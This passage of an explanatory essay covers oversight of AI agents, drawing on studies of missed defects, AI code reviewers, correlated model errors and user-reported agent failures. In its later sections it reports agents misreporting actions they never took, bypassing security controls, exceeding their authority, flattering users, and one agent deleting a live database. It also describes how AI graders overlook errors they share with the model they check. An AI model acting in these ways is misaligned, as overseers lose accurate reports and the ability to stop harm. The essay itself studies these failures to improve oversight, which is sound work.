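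That ranking depends on small differences (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model). When mistakes are penalized this heavily, the score is close to the average probability of error that people assigned to wrong answers, so they would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

People also use human difficulty to predict AI failures even when it doesn't help. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 mathematics problems on which ChatGPT 3.5's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones, though difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as when they predicted another person's results.

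In a second experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to a person or the AI and saw the result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. 55% of participants who used an AI with a name and a human-like manner ended up choosing this policy, compared with 73% of those who used a plain "black box". A supervisor who knows the clerks' record well could make the same mistake, especially if the refund agent sounds like a clerk.

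A newer experiment suggests that people can cope with errors unlike a human's if the pattern is clear. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the AI, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five, but errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids measurably more than errors on hard ones.

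Participants also seem to have reacted too little to the errors. The AI's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, and a proportional cut would have lowered the 27-cent bid to 15 cents. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment can't show whether current models' real failures are clear enough for people to learn.

### Foreseeable errors and catchable errors

Suppose the agent makes errors on 5 of every 100 refunds and a supervisor checks all 100. If the errors look absurd to a clerk, such as a refund to someone who only asked about opening hours, the supervisor might miss 10% of them, so 0.5 get through on average. If the errors occur where clerks also err, such as on returns under a vague policy, the supervisor may misread the policy the same way and miss, say, 60% of them, so 3 get through. Zhou and colleagues found that people often overlook models' errors on hard questions, which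 fits this pattern.

Human-like errors are therefore easier to foresee and harder to catch. Whether they do more damage than absurd errors depends on how many refunds the supervisor has time to check. Suppose the human-like errors all fall on 20 contested returns, which the supervisor checks first, while the absurd errors are spread evenly over all 100 returns.

| Refunds checked (of 100) | Human-like errors that get through | Absurd errors that get through |
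|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 44 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

A supervisor who checks only 20 refunds does better with human-like errors, but one who can check more than about 44 does better with absurd ones. This threshold would change with different miss rates.

Automatic checks, such as the search for duplicate payments, avoid the trade-off because they don't depend on the supervisor's judgment. Familiar tasks usually have more of these checks.

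### Experts who approve wrong work

People who know a task well can still misuse AI advice on it. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which high-quality AI predictions didn't make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. The London breast-screening readers also rejected good advice when they overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. But the MASAI trial showed that poor results can be avoided.

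*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 programmers used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks on two, and passed them despite a hidden defect on the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

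The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers also traced how far each attempt got.

| Step reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
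| Fixed it | 26 |

(The programmers fixed the other two defects by less targeted checking or by reading the code.)

The biggest drop came between the first two steps. Most programmers checked the code, but many only reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. Once they had evidence of the defect, they usually recognised and fixed it. Noticing an error therefore depended heavily on expecting it, and a human track record could help a lot with that. A bug log that listed "refunds missing from totals" would have suggested the right test, entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance is zero.

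A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. Experienced engineers working on their own code might do better, since the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and most participants rated their Python skills as intermediate.

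### How much review happens at work

In the laboratory, everyone had to look at the agent's work, but elsewhere people often don't. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

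*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more review at 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. People there reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without detected AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those written with detected AI use, and it fell below 30% for users who run fleets of agents. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as in early 2024, and 46% as many for other code.

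Less review doesn't necessarily let more defects through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its engineers a target of doubling their output. Engineers who submitted an AI-written pull request were 5.3 percentage points more likely than usual to submit a bug fix within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seemed to be doing more work in general, rather than spending noticeably more of their effort on bugs. The researchers call the result only suggestive because they couldn't link a fix to the change that had made it necessary.

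### AI reviewers and shared errors

A company that can't review everything may use a second AI to check the first. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, using three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 repairs that agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong repairs at low effort and 45% at high effort. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, accepted 78% and 51%.

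Such a reviewer is still useful. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected only 27 of 315 correct repairs, or about 9%. If one repair in six is wrong, and Opus at high effort also rejects 9% of correct ones, about 9% of the repairs it approves would be wrong, compared with 17% before review.

The true miss rates may be lower because, for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the failed test may have checked for something the original request didn't require. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes a code-review tool. In the study, Opus was also more likely to accept a wrong repair when it could recall the official fix from its training, so a reviewer's familiarity with a problem may not help it catch errors.

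Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

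Suppose the agent gets 10 of 100 refunds wrong, and a reviewing model would itself get 5 of those 10 wrong. If the reviewer chooses the same wrong amount as the agent 60% of the time, it will approve 3 of the agent's errors. If it chose at random among three wrong amounts, it would approve fewer than 2 on average.

As with Arthur's puzzles, wrong answer keys could explain some of this agreement, especially between accurate models. But if the shared errors are real, a model grading other models could mark those errors as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

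A human and an AI reviewer may therefore miss different errors. The supervisor is more likely to overlook a misreading that clerks share, and the second model is more likely to overlook one that other models share. Using both should catch more errors than using two supervisors or two models, as long as the supervisor doesn't just defer to the model.

### The failures that users meet

People who use agents every day report many failures that have little to do with wrong answers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 accounts of agents that departed from what users expected. It sorted these accounts into 23 categories. The most common were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected plan (11.5%) and reporting actions the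 agent had never taken (10.3%). Most of the posts came from communities that discuss coding or running models at home.

A manager would recognise some of these failures, because human staff also ignore instructions and report unfinished work as done. But staff records contain nothing like the agent that apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. Over time, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21%, while failures to stop at the right time or to limit costs became more common.

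The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only half described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After the users read short scenarios, every category was recognised from experience by at least one of them. For example, 13 of 16 users had encountered excessive flattery, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. This suggests that a written list of past failures helps overseers even when they have seen the failures themselves, whether the list comes from clerks or from agents.

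Users tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (correlation −0.61 across categories). They ranked bypassing a security control as the most severe, and 5 of 17 users said they had experienced it. Some of the others may have experienced it without noticing.

In the longer term, users who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures they described. They tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it had exceeded its authority, and to check its work by hand after it had misreported what it did. One user began to inspect every code change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary.

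A supervisor who recognises every error may still be too late to stop it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does before a person is next involved. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database, and the founder learned of it afterwards. A rule like the $500 approval limit gives someone a chance to stop a large payment, provided the company still applies it to the agent.

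### When the human record stops growing

Once the agent settles all the refunds, the clerks' record ends. It will contain no human errors on next year's products or new kinds of fraud, and the supervisors will no longer get the practice they learned from when recognising mistakes. Bainbridge warned of this loss of skill in 1983, and one AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described their own coding skills as "getting rusty".

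In the same study, programmers who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If supervisors' skills declined from the advanced level to the beginner level, the number of defects that got through would double, from about 2.1 in 5 to 4.2 in 5. But the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, and comparing different people can't show how fast anyone's skills decline.

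The retailer could slow the decline by having clerks settle a random 2% of requests without the agent. With 50,000 requests a year, that would add 1,000 cases to the human record, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. It would also give the supervisors regular practice.

### Oversight without a record

Nobody seems to have compared how many errors overseers catch on familiar and novel tasks of similar difficulty. Any difference might be hard to detect, because catch rates vary widely among familiar tasks. In the Python experiment, programmers fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.

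Experts can sometimes predict AI failures on novel work without a record of human errors. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A scientist could use such expert ratings to choose which predictions to doubt, but checking a prediction may require running the experiment.

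Checking can be difficult even when the evidence is available. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of new research papers. Some reviews claimed to have found errors in the papers' code. One scientist confirmed several of these claims by asking Claude Code, another AI, and accepted that other claims might be right without reading the code manually. These are individual comments, so they don't show how common such shortcuts are. An expert who uses one model to check another may miss errors that both models make.

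*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing the results misses errors and nobody can list every possible failure in advance. Live supervision would help with actions that can't be undone, but it is harder on a novel task because the supervisor may not know what a wrong step looks like. If the refund agent pays a clerk's usual customer too little, the customer will probably complain and the policy will show the correct amount. If it concedes too much to a customer's AI shopping agent, the other side has no reason to complain, and the retailer may have no earlier settlement to compare with this one.
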